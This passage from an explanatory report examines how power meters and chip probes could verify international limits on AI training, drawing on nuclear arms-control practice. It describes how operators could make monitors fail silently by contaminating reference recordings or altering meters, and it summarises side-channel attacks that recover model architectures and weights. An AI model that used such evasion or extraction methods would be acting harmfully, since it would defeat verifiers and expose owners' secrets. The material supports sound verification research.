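An alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged a run that went through all the steps of training and then discarded the results. A higher score doesn't mean training is more likely. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration, so the verifier would have to investigate before accusing the operator.

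The experiment is good evidence that the approach can work on one chip with a short list of declared workloads. It is much weaker evidence that the approach would work in a frontier data centre. Llama 3 405B has about 2,400 times as many parameters as Kimpson's model, and no probe in the experiment covered more than one GPU. The experiment also didn't test disguises that adapt to the detector, or the disguise that had reduced detection most in earlier studies. The site-meter simulations by Kimpson and colleagues don't provide the missing evidence, because their detector used declared work only to set its threshold.

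### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson also changed the reference recordings to see how the check would fail. In a loud failure, declared work sets off alarms, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work.

| Work used to fit the model | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden episodes | Alarms on declared work | Outcome |
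|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers, processing prompts, idling | Generating answers, idling | All 188 detected | One in 8.8 hours | Working |
| Generating answers | Generating answers | 164 of 188 began with an alarm already on | On for 99.97% of idle time | Loud failure |
| Generating answers | Generating answers, idling | All 188 missed | None | Silent failure |

The second row could result from an honest oversight in which the operator declares all three kinds of work but the inspectors record only one. The alarm then stays on almost continuously while the chip is idle, which makes the monitor useless but also makes the fault obvious.

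In the third row, the inspectors recorded idling but used the recording only to set the threshold. The model was fitted only to answer generation, so idling scores high. To let 95% of the declared windows pass, the threshold has to rise from 0.629 to 0.786, which is also above the scores of the hidden training. The monitor therefore misses all of the hidden training, even though nobody cheated in setting the threshold. It even appears slightly better than the working monitor, because it never raises a false alarm.

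A dishonest operator could cause the same kind of failure by including some training in the reference recordings. In Kimpson's tests, a few per cent was enough to make the monitor miss some hidden training, and it also raised fewer false alarms on declared work. A verifier therefore can't take a low false-alarm rate as reassurance unless it knows exactly what the recordings contain.

The verifier can check for silent failure by having the chip run known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged every window of openly run training, while the silently failing monitor in the table flagged 0.17% of windows.

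Passing this test isn't enough, though. With one contaminated reference, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of openly run training but none of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. The tests need to include training as close to the declared work as a cheating operator could plausibly make it. This removes part of the method's appeal, because a verifier who can build the monitor without examples of hidden training still needs them to be sure it works.

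### The access a clean recording needs

A verifier can't simply accept the operator's recordings. Its inspectors have to be present and confirm that the chip is running the declared work and nothing else. They can't use power readings for this, because the verifier doesn't yet have a reliable recording to compare them with. Reading the code helps, but Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to be sure they are seeing the code that is actually running. The method therefore still requires intrusive access, but only for short periods.

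One visit is unlikely to be enough to build a reference. Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of answer generation on a single day. On average, they flagged 29% of the windows recorded on other days, even though the declared work was the same, and 11% of the windows in the rest of their own run. The full reference, which drew on several days, flagged only 5 of 850 answer-generation windows. It was less consistent on idle windows, flagging 0.1% on the test day and 9% on the next, although the second figure comes from a much shorter recording.

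An agreement that relied on this method would have to let inspectors return on several days, run known training jobs on the operator's machines, and repeat the process when the declared work changed. The operator would lose some computing time during each visit. Someone would also have to protect the recordings between visits, since altering them later could do as much damage as contaminating them at the start.

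Baker and colleagues proposed making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware, which would prevent the operator from running anything else during the recording. But the verifier would then compare those recordings with traces from the operator's chips, and an experiment on one GPU can't show whether the recordings would remain accurate for different chips.

### The genuine-warhead problem

Nuclear arms-control researchers have a similar problem, and Kimpson also makes this comparison. A treaty that limited warheads might need inspectors to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, without learning how it works. In the template approach, inspectors measure the radiation from a warhead known to be genuine and check whether other objects give the same result.

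The comparison itself can work well. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that Pantex, an American nuclear weapons plant, has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers. The system's successor needs only 16 numbers per measurement.

The harder problem is finding a genuine warhead to measure as the template. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser call this the approach's most fundamental challenge. If the inspected country supplied a fake, other fakes of the same design would pass.

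*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) gives two requirements that apply equally well to power traces. A method should clear every real warhead (completeness) and raise an alarm on every fake (soundness). A loud failure of Kimpson's monitor is a failure of completeness, and a silent one is a failure of soundness.

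*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017) suggests how inspectors might obtain a genuine template. They would arrive unannounced at a missile site and choose a warhead at random from one of the missiles. Both countries would then guard it together until the comparison was complete. The warhead would probably be real, because the country's deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. Inspectors could gain more confidence by comparing warheads from several missiles.

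An AI inspector could try something similar by arriving unannounced at a data centre and recording its power use while it serves paying customers. The operator has a strong commercial reason to run that service. But this is weaker evidence than a warhead on a missile, because a chip can serve customers and do other work at the same time. The inspector has to establish both that the chip is doing the declared work and that it is doing nothing else. Comparing several chips would help only if the undeclared work differed between them.

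The problem remains unsolved even for warheads. Vavrek and colleagues say a complete solution would require classified knowledge of who had held a country's weapons and when. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, demonstrate a measuring circuit simple enough for inspectors to examine part by part, but they leave the choice of template to treaty negotiators. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the issue by counting missiles and bombers.

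Nuclear researchers also need known objects to test their instruments. Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, a presentation to a US–China workshop, says that researchers need many similar and different items to find out how closely an object can be expected to match its template. In tests at Pantex, instruments could clearly distinguish types of weapon but had great difficulty identifying individual ones. A power trace may have the same limitation. It might show that a chip is generating answers with a certain kind of model, but not which version of the model it is or what the answers are for.

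### An operator with many changing models

Yan and Glaser report broad agreement that templates suit inspections of many items of the same type. For items that differ but share certain features, measuring those features directly works better. Either method could suit a data centre, depending on how many kinds of work it runs and how often they change.

The method could scale if large AI services are as repetitive as Scher and Thiergart expect. They think a large share of AI chips will run a fairly small number of workload types, mostly inference with the best models and the best-value ones. Thousands of chips might then share a few reference recordings. Kimpson's single detector accepted all three kinds of declared work, so the verifier may not need a separate detector for each kind. An update that changed only a model's parameters might not require a new recording, since the chip would carry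 out the same sequence of operations, but this needs testing. If an agreement requires operators to declare all their workloads, they can't introduce a new one unnoticed and later use it to explain away every strange trace.

Each new type of workload with its own power pattern requires another round of access to the operator's code. Suppose an operator serves 20 models and changes each one once a month in a way that alters its power trace. It would need 240 new sets of recordings a year. If each set took three sessions on different days, as Kimpson's reference for answer generation did, inspectors would have to witness 720 recordings a year for one company. The operator would have to either wait for the recordings before each release or run new work without a valid reference.

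Adding recordings might also make the check less sensitive. Each new workload widens the range of traces the monitor must accept, and undeclared work may be easier to hide within a wider range. Kimpson's scores left little margin for a loss of sensitivity, even with three kinds of declared work. Real services also vary with the number of users and the length of their prompts, and the recordings would have to cover that variation too. Kimpson didn't test how accuracy or cost would change as the declaration grew.

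A probe on every chip would be expensive and could produce many false alarms. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the 59,500 chips in the earlier 100 MW example would produce nearly 7,000 an hour. The verifier could ignore most of these by investigating only when many chips departed from their declared work together, as they would in a large undeclared training run.

A shared meter would avoid the cost of so many probes but would record a mixture of jobs. If 100 identical servers could each run any of ten declared workloads, there would be more than four trillion possible mixes, even counting only how many servers ran each workload and not which ones. Inspectors could never record them all. They might be able to calculate the expected trace of a mix from separate recordings of its jobs, but Kimpson's experiment doesn't test this.

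Predicting a workload's trace from its code and hardware would remove much of the need for recordings, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. A verifier could also check declarations against different evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This would add another kind of monitoring, but the verifier wouldn't need a new power recording for every model.

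On present evidence, the method best suits parts of a data centre that run a short, stable list of inference services. An agreement could reserve certain halls for this work and give each its own meters. Operators could develop and test new models elsewhere, under closer inspection, but they would lose some freedom to move jobs between machines, which is one of the main ways they keep expensive chips busy.

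## What closer measurement reveals to the verifier

Probes near the chips, recordings of declared work and time to inspect the code all make a power check more reliable, but they also give the verifier information unrelated to compliance. The verifier may be a rival government, so even an operator that follows every rule has reasons to refuse it access. Nuclear arms control faces the same objection. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), concern about leaked design information has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. States fear that an adversary who learned how their weapons work could adjust its countermeasures. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that no state has yet tried to confirm that warheads were dismantled under an agreement with another party.

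### What researchers have recovered from physical signals

A side channel is a physical by-product of computing, such as power draw or electromagnetic radiation, that carries information about the computation. Researchers have mostly used power side channels to extract encryption keys, but a growing number are using them to study AI models.

The easiest thing to recover is a model's architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of its layers. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, 2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable while the chip processed a single query. From the signal they worked out the network's layout and hyperparameters (design settings such as the size of each layer). They needed to know the input's dimensions but not its contents. This is close to what a verifier might do, since Gargiulo and Kulp also clamped their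 probe around a GPU's power cables.

Other attackers didn't need to touch the cable. *Energon* (2025) used power and temperature readings available to any ordinary user of a shared GPU. It identified the family of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an average accuracy of over 89%, and its hyperparameters with 100% accuracy. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes a similar attack that used high-rate power traces from cloud GPUs. In 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented ModelSpy, which reconstructs a model's architecture from a GPU's radiation, measured several metres away. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that it identifies layer structure with up to 97.6% accuracy.

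Recovering a model's weights, its trained parameters, is much harder. *BarraCUDA* extracted them from image-processing networks on NVIDIA's small Jetson computers, assuming an attacker with full physical control of the device. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) also used a Jetson, with a probe directly above the exposed chip taking 20 billion readings a second. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. This typically took 100,000 recordings or more, and they made the task easier by choosing the network's inputs. Llama 3 405B has about 1.4 billion times as many weights as that layer.

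Horvath and colleagues also pointed an antenna at a gaming GPU running a Llama model with one billion parameters. From up to a metre away, through glass, they detected radiation that changed with the model's weights. They call this part of their work exploratory, but point out that a thief may not need every weight. Many companies adapt a public model by changing a small fraction of its parameters, and only those would be worth stealing.

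Users' data can also leak. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) reports that physical attacks have recovered private inputs from several types of chip. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that reconstructed users' text from the sequence of "experts" (specialised sub-networks) that a language model activated.

All the experiments described here measured a chip at close range or read its built-in sensors. They don't show that anyone could steal a frontier model from the combined power draw of thousands of chips. But a verifier would have advantages that most of these attackers lacked, including months of recordings, detailed knowledge of the hardware and perhaps a declaration of what it was running.

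### Commercial secrets, military secrets and the equipment itself

An AI company would want to protect its architectures, weights, training methods and timetable. A verifier could use readings from a site meter to tell when a large training run starts, how often it stops and when it ends. With other facts, the verifier might also be able to estimate roughly how large the model is.

Suppose the meter at the 100 MW site in the earlier example shows a training cycle of one second. A rival who knows that the site has 59,500 H100s, and assumes that they run at 40% of peak speed, can put the work per cycle at 2.35 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. So:

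parameters × tokens per cycle = 2.35 × 10<sup>19</sup> ÷ 6 ≈ 3.9 × 10<sup>18</sup>

If the rival assumes that each cycle uses 16 million tokens, it estimates that the model has about 245 billion parameters. Assuming 8 million tokens raises the estimate to about 490 billion. Nobody has tested this rough method at a real site, but it relies on the same rhythm that the verifier uses to detect training.

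Governments have different worries. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks, that monitoring might teach a rival state how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national-security work. Power data bears on all three. A site whose load jumps during a military crisis is probably connected to it, and a record of outages shows how dependable a country's computing is. An agreement could exempt military sites, but they would then be an obvious place to do prohibited work. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore plans for treaties that might have to cover even very sensitive uses by armies and intelligence agencies.

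The monitoring equipment poses a separate risk, whichever readings the parties have agreed on. It would sit in the operator's building for years with a power supply and a way to send out results. A device that secretly contained an antenna, or recorded faster than agreed, could be used to attempt the attacks described above from closer than most spies could get. The $3 sensor suggests that neither size nor cost would prevent this. Baker and colleagues call for extensive vetting of sensors and limits on their capabilities, and each side would want to inspect the equipment before trusting it.

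### The case that assurance and secrecy conflict

Daley gives the strongest version of the argument that these fears could prevent an agreement. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Both governments want warning of what the other is doing, but the means of getting it create new problems. The argument has four steps:

1. More assurance requires more data.
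2. More data exposes more secrets.
3. Withholding data to protect those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance.
4. Doubt leads to demands for more data, which brings back the fear of exposure.

Power measurement provides good evidence for the first step. In the A100 experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the bound on hidden compute fell from 1.16 to 0.34 only if the verifier could re-run the declared work. To do that, the verifier needs the operator's program and data and the job's clock speed.

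More data exposes more secrets partly because the same cluster may do permitted research, commercial work and intelligence analysis. Daley also argues that even narrow compliance reports become revealing when combined. A series of them could show the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and adding satellite images, hiring and publications could show when its next model is due. The verifier can also store the data, so an operator deciding what to release has to consider what a rival's AI systems might infer from it years later.

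If the operator withholds data, the verifier has to accept more doubt about compliance. How much doubt to accept is a political decision, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter proof. Better analysis software doesn't necessarily help, because it is better at finding secrets as well as violations. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

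The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 show how this can happen. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections would have given each side assurance but also a chance to spy. This was not the only disagreement, but the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

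The argument explains well why negotiations stall, but its steps are tendencies, and power measurement has exceptions. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy at a much lower sampling rate because most of the useful signal lay below 20 kilohertz. Kimpson similarly found 99.3% of the variation in a training trace below that frequency. A verifier could therefore keep most of the assurance with a small fraction of the readings. Some facts are also far more useful to a verifier than to a spy. For example, confirming a declared job's number format greatly narrows the range of possible energy per operation but reveals very little about the model.

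Daley suggests that the conflict might be eased by a requirement he calls filterability, under which the monitoring system must separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected party must also be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it conjecture whether this could work against a state, and expects it to slow the cycle of doubt and demands without ending it.

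### Asking for less data

Some claims need so little data that checking them reveals almost nothing else to the verifier. If an agreement requires a hall to stay shut down, a monthly energy total near zero is good evidence. For a limit on a site's power, the meter could release only the highest reading each month. But detecting a large training run takes about two readings a second, and checking a chip against its declaration takes a probe much closer to the hardware.

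The table compares what a site meter at 2 hertz and a chip probe at 10 megahertz could expose.

| What the verifier might learn | Site meter, 2 readings a second | Probe on one GPU's cable, 10 million readings a second |
|---|---|---|
| Readings in a day | 172,800 | 864 billion |
| Whether training is running | Shown in simulation | Measured, with 97% accuracy on one H200 |
| Timing of large runs | Conjecture, but very likely | Conjecture, but likely if the chip takes part |
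| Size or architecture of the model | Conjecture: a rough size at best | Likely: Maia and colleagues recovered architectures from a GPU's power cable |
| Weights | Conjecture: implausible | Conjecture: Horvath and colleagues used readings 2,000 times as fast, taken above the chip |
| Users' inputs | Conjecture: implausible | Conjecture: studies of other hardware and signals suggest some risk |

None of the studies described here measured what information a site meter leaks, so most of its column is based on physical reasoning. In the half-second between readings, the 59,500 chips in the example would perform about 10<sup>19</sup> operations. The meter combines the power for all the chips and for cooling into one number, so it's hard to see how anyone could detect the effect of a single weight or word.

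Coarse readings therefore protect a company's models much better than they protect a state's strategic information. A site's capacity, its outages and a sudden rise in its load show up clearly at two readings a second. The operator could delay the data or release only monthly figures, but the meter data would still show a rival how much power the site can use.

### From a current probe to a yes-or-no answer

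Another option is to collect detailed data but prevent the verifier from seeing it. In warhead inspections, Vavrek and colleagues describe an information barrier as an electronic or software layer that shields the classified measurements and shows the inspector only a pass or fail. Kimpson did not build one for power traces, but the single-GPU monitor described earlier already reduces a detailed recording to an alarm. A sealed box could carry out its steps:

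1. A probe measures the chip's supply current, and a converter turns it into numbers.
2. A processor calculates the features of each five-second window and then deletes the readings.
3. The processor scores the features against the reference recordings and records an alarm if enough windows pass the threshold.
4. At agreed times, the box shows whether there has been an alarm since the last report.

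A probe as fast as Kimpson's would take about 17 billion readings a day. If it reported once a day, the verifier would receive a single yes or no, and even a yes would not show what the chip had been doing.

The barrier works only if both parties trust it, but they need to trust different things about each component.

| Component | What the verifier must trust | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
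| Probe | It measures all the current the chip draws | It contains no other sensor |
| Converter and processor | They use live readings and calculate the agreed score | They keep and send nothing else |
| Reference recordings and threshold | The recordings contain only permitted work, and nobody has changed the threshold | The recordings stay inside the box |
| Output | It shows every alarm | It carries no hidden message |

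Some of these conditions are hard to meet. Kimpson's probe, for example, missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board. The processor is a deeper problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* explains that nobody can yet fully inspect a modern digital chip, because its parts are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. The paper demonstrates a barrier made from analogue circuits, which identified a depleted uranium fake with high confidence by comparing it with an item of highly enriched uranium. An analogue circuit could probably check whether a site's energy use had passed a limit, but Kimpson's detector, with its 500 decision trees, would be much harder to build that way.

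Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot in combination, since twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from more than a million. If the verifier could change the reference recordings freely, it could load the trace of a suspected model and see whether the chip matched. The operator would therefore need a veto over changes to the recordings, the threshold and the reporting schedule. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* proposes a way to measure how much an inspector learns from a check, given what the inspector already knew and which details need protection. A similar measure for power traces would let negotiators compare designs by how much information they reveal.

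Even the choice of test can reveal sensitive information. Vavrek and colleagues warn that the properties used to recognise a real warhead may themselves be secret. Nuclear researchers have tried to avoid this problem by comparing objects without revealing any design information. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of such a method in an experiment. Whether this could work with power traces is conjecture.

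An information barrier also makes mistakes harder to find. A verifier that sees only "no alarm" can't rule out a silent failure, so it would still need to test the box with known training runs. After an alarm, even a false one, the verifier will want to see the raw trace to find out what happened. If every alarm gave it access, false alarms at the rate of Kimpson's monitor would let it see each chip's trace almost three times a day.

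### A facility both sides trust

Sensitive checks could instead take place somewhere that neither party controls alone. Baker and colleagues propose re-running declared work and analysing the power readings in trusted clusters, small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. In principle, the verifier would receive the result without seeing the model, data or code that re-running the work normally exposes.

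*Verification for International AI Governance* describes a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Data centres would contain hardware built only for verification, and a separate data centre that both sides had verified would analyse the sensitive data. This separate data centre could be in a neutral location.

Neither system is ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. This is an expert forecast, but it deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including secret military uses and training spread across many small sites. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper had not been through formal peer review, give no comparable date. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but many of the technologies don't exist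 yet or haven't been tested against determined attackers. For the power-sensor layer, engineers still have to develop suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, learn to predict a job's power use from its code, and find ways to detect programs written to fool a partial re-run.

A trusted facility would also concentrate the risk. It would be an extremely attractive target for spies because it would handle models and data from competing companies and perhaps rival states. Its computers would contain the same kind of digital chips that nobody can fully inspect. Baker and colleagues suggest their trusted clusters could be small, which would at least leave less equipment to guard.

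Military work is the hardest case, because a state may want to hide a job's existence as well as its contents. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A government that moved its military computing out of large commercial data centres could allow closer monitoring of those centres, but it would still have to convince its rivals that the separate military sites weren't being used for prohibited training.

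## Chain of custody for the meter and its data

Every detection rate and bound described so far depends on the operator not tampering with the meter, since an operator who could alter the readings wouldn't need to disguise any training. Kimpson and colleagues assumed in their site-meter simulations that the verifier owned the meter and the operator never touched it. Kimpson made the same assumption about the current probe in the single-GPU experiment.

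The chain of custody has to be complete, because a gap at any stage can make the later records worthless, however carefully people kept them.

### What each side needs to know

The verifier needs to know that the meter reports power use accurately, and the operator, who is worried about the espionage described in the previous section, needs to know that it does nothing else.

The obvious ways to reassure either the verifier or the operator would worry the other. If the verifier builds the meter in secret and delivers it sealed, it can trust the readings, but the operator does not know what is inside. An operator that opens the meter to check could also alter it. Encrypting the data protects them from outsiders but also prevents the operator from seeing what leaves its building.

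Baker and colleagues suggest giving each side its own evidence. All parties would agree on a simple, published design. The operator would scan the meters, take apart a random sample and watch the factory make and assemble them. It would also physically limit what the meters can transmit. The verifier would buy from suppliers it trusts, review the design itself and use enclosures that reveal tampering.

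This eases the conflict because the operator can take apart meters that will never measure its power. It learns what the installed meters contain without opening them, provided the sample is representative.

### Design and manufacture

A site meter is much easier to vet than an AI chip. It needs to take only a few readings a second, so it could use an old, slow processor running a short program. Linux, by comparison, has millions of lines of code, and Baker and colleagues note that more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities have been found in it in recent years. Engineers from both sides could read every line of the meter's program. They might also prove mathematically that it meets its specification, though such proofs are laborious and rarely practical for complex software.

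Publishing the design lets both sides look for flaws, but a cheating operator might find one first and keep quiet about it. Baker and colleagues think it may be best to publish some details of a verification system and keep others secret. Keeping parts of the meter's design secret would be a problem, though, because the operator couldn't vet them.

A factory might not follow the published design. Representatives of both sides can watch production, and specialists can check finished chips by removing the layers one at a time, scanning each with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the published layout. This is daunting for modern chips, which can have up to 100 layers, but a meter could use older chips with larger features. The examination destroys the chip, so specialists can check only a sample.

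The meter's firmware, its built-in software, needs a separate check. Corrupted firmware could report that it is intact, so Baker and colleagues suggest that specialists may have to scan the memory that stores it.

The meter also needs a secret key to sign its readings. A hardware designer can normally approve firmware updates, and anyone who obtained that authority or the secret key could make false readings look genuine. It would be safer for the meter to generate its own key after leaving the factory, and for later firmware changes to be blocked. The verifier needs a way to cancel a stolen key.

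### Choosing which meters to open

Suppose a shipment contains 20 meters, 2 of which somebody has altered, and experts take 5 at random and dismantle them. The first altered meter escapes if it is among the 15 left over. The second then has to be among the other 14 of the remaining 19:

chance of missing both = (15 ÷ 20) × (14 ÷ 19) ≈ 55%

The experts therefore have a 45% chance of finding at least one altered meter. If they dismantle 10, the chance of missing both is (10 ÷ 20) × (9 ÷ 19), or about 24%, so the chance of finding at least one rises to 76%.

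| Altered meters among 20 | Chance of finding one after opening 5 | Chance of finding one after opening 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% |
| 5 | 81% | 98% |
| 10 | 98% | More than 99.9% |

Opening meters at random is a good way to detect a bad batch but a poor way to detect a single altered meter. To be 95% sure of finding at least one of two altered meters, the experts would have to open 16 of the 20.

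These figures also assume that the experts always recognise an altered meter when they open it. If they recognise it only 80% of the time, the 45% falls to 37%.

Meters are so cheap compared with the chips that the parties could order far more than they need. At the price of $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues cite, the chips at the 100 MW site in the earlier example cost about $1.8 billion. If that site needs three meters, the supplier could deliver 20. The two sides could pick three at random to install, and their experts could dismantle the other 17 together. A single altered meter would have an 85% chance of being among those dismantled. This protects the operator against a verifier who wants to spy as much as it protects the verifier.

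Neither side should be able to influence which meter is chosen. One simple method is to number the meters from 0 to 19 and have each side put a whole number in a sealed envelope. They open the envelopes together, add the numbers, divide by 20 and take the meter whose number matches the remainder. If the numbers are 17 and 46, the sum is 63 and the remainder is 3, so they take meter 3. The result is random as long as at least one side picked its number so that every remainder was equally likely, and neither side knew the other's number.

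Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors continue random checks after installation by routinely examining a sample of the enclosures in use. For example, if 2 of 20 installed meters have been altered, inspectors who remove 5 at random on each visit and replace them with sound ones have a 91% chance of catching at least one altered meter within four visits.

### Shipping and installation

If anyone gets access to the chosen meters before installation, the two sides can no longer infer what is inside them from the meters they dismantled. They could prevent this by keeping the chosen meters in a container with a seal from each side, or by having a representative of each side stay with it. Hecla and Danagoulian's plan for a warhead template, described earlier, relies on similar joint custody. For the meters, the evidence of custody would be a signed log of everyone who handled the container,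 with the seal numbers and photographs from each handover.

Installers then have to put the meter on the right cable. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear arms control, host representatives have for decades accompanied inspectors throughout their visits. Under the same arrangement at a data centre, the operator could see that the inspectors fitted the meter and left nothing else behind, and the inspectors could see where each cable led.

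The meter is only part of the measuring system. A three-phase supply of 100 MW at 13,800 volts, the voltage of the utility connection described earlier, carries about 4,200 amperes in each conductor, far too much for an ordinary meter. Separate instrument transformers reduce the current and voltage by known ratios, which the meter uses to calculate the original values. The inspectors therefore also have to check and seal the transformers, the wiring between them and the meter, and the ratios in the meter's settings.

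### Calibration and small errors

Even an untouched meter has some error. Random noise averages out over time, and Kimpson and colleagues assume that their trusted meter has no other kind of error. But if a meter always reads slightly low, measuring for longer doesn't remove the error.

If a meter on a 100 MW supply reads 0.5% low, it misses 0.5 MW:

0.5 MW ÷ 1.4 kW per chip = about 357 chips

This assumes that all the missing power reaches the computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.2, it would be about 298 chips.

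The error matters little at a single site because, under the earlier assumptions for H100s, 357 chips would take about 22 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 16-bit format. But meters of the same model may share a fault. If the meters at 50 such sites all read 0.5% low, the unrecorded power could run about 17,900 chips. Working together, those chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than six months.

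Nuclear inspectors distinguish errors in a similar way. *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), a handbook by the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes three kinds of check. Inspectors can find missing items by counting. To find items with part of their material missing, they use instruments accurate to a few per cent. To detect small amounts diverted over a long period, they send samples to laboratories whose methods are typically accurate to better than 1%.

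Inspectors could check each installed power meter by connecting a portable reference meter beside it for a few days, and could occasionally send a randomly chosen meter to a laboratory that both sides trust. They could also compare readings with the utility's billing meter, provided that the utility is independent of the operator. A data centre drawing a steady 100 MW uses 72,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days, so a 0.5% disagreement would be 360 megawatt-hours. A visit would be justified if the gap were larger than the two meters' known errors could explain.

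Better calibration would at first lower the hidden-compute bound only slightly. Kimpson and colleagues allowed for a 5% error in the A100's own energy counter, which accounted for 7.9 of the 41.2 watts of uncertainty in idle power. By their formula, removing this error would lower the worst-case bound from 1.16 to 1.13. Calibration matters more once the verifier has eliminated most other uncertainties. Meter error accounts for about a third of their lowest bound, 0.030.

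A constant percentage error does not affect the test for training. If the meter reads 0.5% low, the fluctuations shrink by the same proportion at every frequency, and the error cancels out because the site-meter detector compares each frequency with the median. Random noise of about this size also matters little. The simulated meter had noise of about 0.5% of the average reading, but within the frequency range the detector searched, the fluctuations from inference had about 10,000 times the spectral power of the noise.

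The meter's timing settings matter more than its scale for detecting training, because averaging over a full second hides much of the rhythm in the power draw. A calibration certificate would therefore have to record the averaging time and reading rate as well as the accuracy.

The choice of sensor also limits what calibration can achieve. Kimpson's probe responds only to current that varies faster than about 34 cycles a second, and it doesn't measure voltage. It could be used to recognise declared work, but no calibration would let it measure the energy the chip used. A verifier who wanted to do both would need a second instrument.

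### Seals

A seal shows whether someone has opened an enclosure. Inspectors attach it so that nobody can get inside without removing or damaging it. Each seal is uniquely identifiable, so inspectors should notice if someone replaces it. Nuclear inspectors use seals on containers of nuclear material and on their own unattended equipment.

In its booklet *IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA calls seals its most frequently used safeguards equipment. An inspector checks a seal's identity and condition, then examines the enclosure, because someone could cut into it and leave the seal intact. The single-use metal seals have been in service for more than 30 years. In 2009, the agency removed and verified 19,662 seals and checked another 8,532 in place, according to its 2011 handbook. It also had 1,133 surveillance cameras deployed.

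Seals also let inspectors keep relying on an earlier calibration. ESARDA (2021), the European safeguards research association, lists preserving earlier measurement results among the purposes of seals and surveillance, because it reduces the need to measure again. If a power meter matched a reference meter when tested and its seal is intact a year later, inspectors have good reason to believe nobody has adjusted it since.

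A broken seal doesn't show who broke it or why; it could have been a spy or a careless electrician. A simple seal also doesn't show when it broke, so the verifier would have to doubt every reading since the last inspection. If inspectors came every three months, those readings could cover the whole 49-day training run in the earlier example. An electronic seal that records when it was opened, or a camera pointed at the meter, would shorten the period in doubt.

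Baker and colleagues would ideally like enclosures that also prevent tampering. Scher and Thiergart describe a proposed enclosure for AI chips that would destroy the chip if it detected interference. A meter could use a milder version that erases its signing key when someone opens it, so that it could no longer produce valid readings. The operator would need protection against accidents, because a power cut or an accidental knock might make an honest site look as if it had tampered with the meter.

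### Signing, storage and analysis

The IAEA requires its unattended equipment to be highly reliable and the source of its data to be verifiable. Some of this equipment sends data to headquarters over connections that the agency doesn't control, so the agency has to authenticate the data and may also encrypt them to protect a state's confidential information. Its handbook also lists reliable time stamps, access control and a guarantee that the sender can't later deny sending the data.

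A power meter could meet most of these requirements with a digital signature:

1. The meter collects a minute of readings and adds the time and a serial number.
2. It uses its secret key to calculate a signature from the whole record.
3. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If even one digit has changed since signing, the check fails.

Gaps in the records' serial numbers show that records are missing, but not why. A battery and a log of the meter's own faults would help to distinguish a power cut from interference.

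A valid signature shows only that the record came from the meter and hasn't changed since it was signed. If the sensor was on the wrong cable, the wrong readings would still carry valid signatures. The physical evidence from earlier steps therefore has to cover everything that happens before the meter converts the sensor's signal into a number.

Signing also suits the operator better than encryption, because the operator can still read the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that in many cases sensors could stay disconnected from the internet. The sensors then couldn't easily send anything to the verifier in secret, and the verifier couldn't command many of them at once, for example to sabotage them.

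A meter taking ten readings a second produces 864,000 a day. At four bytes each, a year of readings takes up about 1.3 gigabytes, so an inspector could collect them on a memory card. The operator could inspect and copy the card first. A rigged meter could still leak information through its signatures, because many signature methods include a random number that could be chosen to carry a hidden message. A signature method that allows only one valid signature for each record would prevent this.

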